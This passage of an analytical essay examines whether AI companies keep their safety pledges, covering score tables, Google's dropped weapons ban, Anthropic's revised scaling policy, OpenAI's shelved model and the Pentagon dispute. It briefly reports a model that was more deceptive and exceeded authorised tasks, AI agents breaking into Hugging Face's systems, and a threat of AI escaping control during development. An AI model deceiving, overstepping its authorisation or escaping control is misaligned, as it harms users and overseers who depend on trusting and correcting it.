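| Anthropic | 46 | 80% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 83% | 2.28 |
| Google | 41 | 77% | 2.01 |
| Meta | 31 | 67% | 1.32 |
| Amazon | 39 | 67% | – |
| IBM | 95 | 53% | – |
| xAI | 14 | – | 0.65 |
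| Mistral | 18 | – | 0.33 |

A company's rank depends heavily on what researchers measure. IBM is far ahead on disclosure but average on the White House commitments, while OpenAI leads on those commitments and scores below average on disclosure. The rankings agree more at the bottom, where xAI and Mistral do badly on both measures that include them.

The institute also found that Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai had no published safety framework. Both had promised to publish one by February 2025 as signatories of the Seoul commitments, which Z.ai signed under its earlier name, Zhipu AI. The institute collected evidence until June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. These are among the clearest broken promises on the public record, because anyone can check whether a company has published a framework.

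According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Some of the new terms depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival is less careful. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

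Stuart Russell, one of the seven graders, goes further on the Future of Life Institute's website, saying that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The revised frameworks make such a release possible, but they do not show that any company intends one. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, which may have influenced its choice of indicators and graders, but anyone can verify the changes in wording by comparing the old and new frameworks.

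### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published its AI principles that June. They listed applications that the company would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The principles still allowed other work for armed forces, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

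In February 2025 Google removed the list. James Manyika and Demis Hassabis explained the new principles in a blog post, *Responsible AI: Our 2024 report and ongoing work* (2025). They described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead, with companies and governments working together to support national security. The new principles include "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

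OpenAI had removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and Meta also reversed earlier bans between 2024 and 2026. Google therefore risked losing defence contracts to rivals that had already lifted their bans. Its stated reason may also be sincere, since people can honestly believe that democracies need the best military AI. But that argument applies much better to defence than to surveillance, which Manyika and Hassabis did not justify separately.

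A researcher who counts principles would barely notice this change, because Google supported human rights both before and after it. The change made a large difference to an employee who objected to a weapons project. In 2024 the employee could cite a ban, but a year later only general language about oversight and international law, which a manager could interpret differently.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

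Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability, such as substantial help with making biological weapons, and the safeguards each level required. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises a TIME report, describes this as a pledge never to train a system without a prior guarantee of adequate safety measures.

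Anthropic's pledge had an escape clause in a footnote, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In 2023 the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it to cover any rival that was about to pass one of the policy's danger levels without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite, notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but concedes that people could easily get the impression that it was a binding promise. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic did not correct that impression.

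On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge, with its board's unanimous approval. A week earlier, Dario Amodei had admitted that the company struggled to balance safety with commercial pressure (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*). Jared Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement:

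- **The danger levels were ambiguous.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials were also inconclusive, and more powerful models had arrived by the time they finished.
- **Governments had moved slowly.** Anthropic had hoped that reaching a dangerous level would help persuade other companies and governments to act together. Instead, politicians had turned towards competition and economic growth.
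- **One company could not provide the strongest safeguards alone.** The research organisation RAND had judged that protecting model weights against the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Williams and Freund mention another reason, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic's staff an incentive not to notice danger. Declaring that a model had reached a higher level could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

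In its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did. It turned more demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. If a competitor has more effective safeguards at a similar cost, Anthropic says it will make a significant effort to match them. The policy includes an appendix on competitors.

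Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an open admission to a promise that the company would break or would avoid by arguing that each new model added only a little risk. They also value the risk reports because these cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use. They worry most that Anthropic largely grades its own work and that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the reports. They also argue that if competition is the obstacle, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds everyone. Anthropic has since published detailed proposals for a federal law.

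The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) is more critical, objecting in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has given up hard barriers to a release and will instead rely on arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic. Mowshowitz also objects that the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. Its record of revisions gives this some support. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, a revision it called minor.

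The new goals can change too. By July 2026 Anthropic had become sceptical that isolated computer networks, one of its security goals, were feasible within a year or two. It announced the change, which is better than dropping the goal without saying so, but a target that the company can revise does not constrain it much. Other changes made the policy stricter. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

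Anthropic also said in April that it was still free to pause whenever it thought it should. In November it delayed part of a model's training, which shows that it can slow down without having promised to. But without such a promise, nobody outside the company can say in advance when it should slow down.

On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the dropped pledge. The signatories included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), and numbered more than 1,000 within a week. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so their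 objections probably differed. Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, which had ranked Anthropic first four months earlier. That ranking does not contradict the statement, because it compared Anthropic with its rivals.

### OpenAI's shelved model

The Preparedness Framework has been OpenAI's policy for testing its models for severe risks since 2023. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results, but the Future of Life Institute criticises OpenAI for letting its leaders override the group.

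In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

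This is good evidence that a safety test can stop a launch at a leading company, but weaker evidence that OpenAI put a principle ahead of profit. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so it went without a new flagship for two to seven weeks longer than planned. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, especially for business customers. And OpenAI had reason to be careful after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

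A company's own staff can still use a model after its release is shelved. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI had finished outside testing of an earlier model only after a period of broad internal use. If the main danger is that an AI system escapes control while helping to build its successor, a decision about public release comes too late to prevent it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

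Anthropic began working with the US military before most of its competitors, but it wanted to exclude the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted no restrictions. Anthropic refused to remove its limits and lost the contract.

The government then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. By law, this label is for suppliers through which an adversary could spy on or sabotage government systems. It lets the government bar their products from its own systems and its contractors' work, so a company given the label can lose much more than one contract.

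In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

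The two rulings concern separate designations under separate laws, so they conflict less directly than they seem to. But the appeals court's reasoning could discourage other companies from making similar promises. A developer that can change or restrict its model after delivery can enforce its principles, and the court treated that ability as a danger to the customer.

The dispute is mainly about whose duty it is to decide what a model may do. Anthropic and the government could both oppose illegal surveillance and still disagree about this. The government holds that the law and the military should decide, while Anthropic also wanted its own limits in the contract. Each side has a reasonable case. An elected government should not normally need a supplier's permission for a lawful operation, but a supplier may decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers wrong.

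Anthropic's limits were narrow. After an American strike in the campaign against Iran reportedly killed around 120 children, Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude. According to the Future of Life Institute, he maintained that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. The limit on autonomous weapons therefore allows AI to help choose targets. It also depends on information about military operations that the company may never receive.

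Anthropic changed its pause pledge around the time of its dispute with the Pentagon, and Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* links the two in its headline. Timing alone is weak evidence of a connection. The pledge covered when Anthropic would develop or release a model, whereas the Pentagon wanted to decide how to use one, so dropping the pledge did nothing to meet the Pentagon's demand.

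### Whether this is ethics washing

If companies published principles only for their reputation, we would expect them to act no differently because of those principles and to abandon them once they became inconvenient. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Mistral and Z.ai took credit for signing the Seoul commitments without publishing the frameworks they had promised. Several companies also treat whistleblowers in ways that do not match their own protection policies. For example, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers rated the quality of Meta's policy as reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that prevents criticism and for other attempts to suppress dissent.

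Other evidence suggests that companies care about more than appearances. Google gave up Project Maven and kept its ban on weapons for nearly seven years. Anthropic built filters to block dangerous questions about biology partly because its own policy required them. It also kept its limits on military use after the government had made clear that they would be expensive. A company that cared only about appearances would probably not have publicly dropped its best-known pledge when it could have kept the wording and relied on a footnote.

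But Anthropic had already benefited from the pledge. For two and a half years, it could attract staff, customers and investors as the company that would stop if it had to, and it never had to stop. Any promise about a distant danger has the same problem, because the company receives praise before it has to act on the promise, if it ever does. A company can make such a promise sincerely and still mislead the people who rely on it.

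How much Anthropic stood to lose probably explains part of the difference between the two cases. The military contract was worth up to $200 million, a small sum for a company that earned billions a year, although the designation put more business at risk. With a long pause, Anthropic could have lost its place among the leading developers. It never faced that larger loss, so its willingness to accept the smaller one in the Pentagon dispute is a poor guide to whether it would have paused.

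These four cases are a poor sample of company conduct. They became news because something dramatic happened at a famous company. A firm that quietly delays a product to fix a bias does not make the news, and neither does one that ignores its own policy. The scores have a similar gap because they mostly cover developers of large models. They would not include the vendor of the hiring tool or the employer that bought it, although those two companies decide how to treat the applicants.

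The largest developers' principles have affected their products and contracts, sometimes to the companies' real disadvantage, so "ethics washing" is too simple a description. But the companies have kept the power to rewrite those principles, and have used it most readily where keeping a promise would have let a competitor get ahead.
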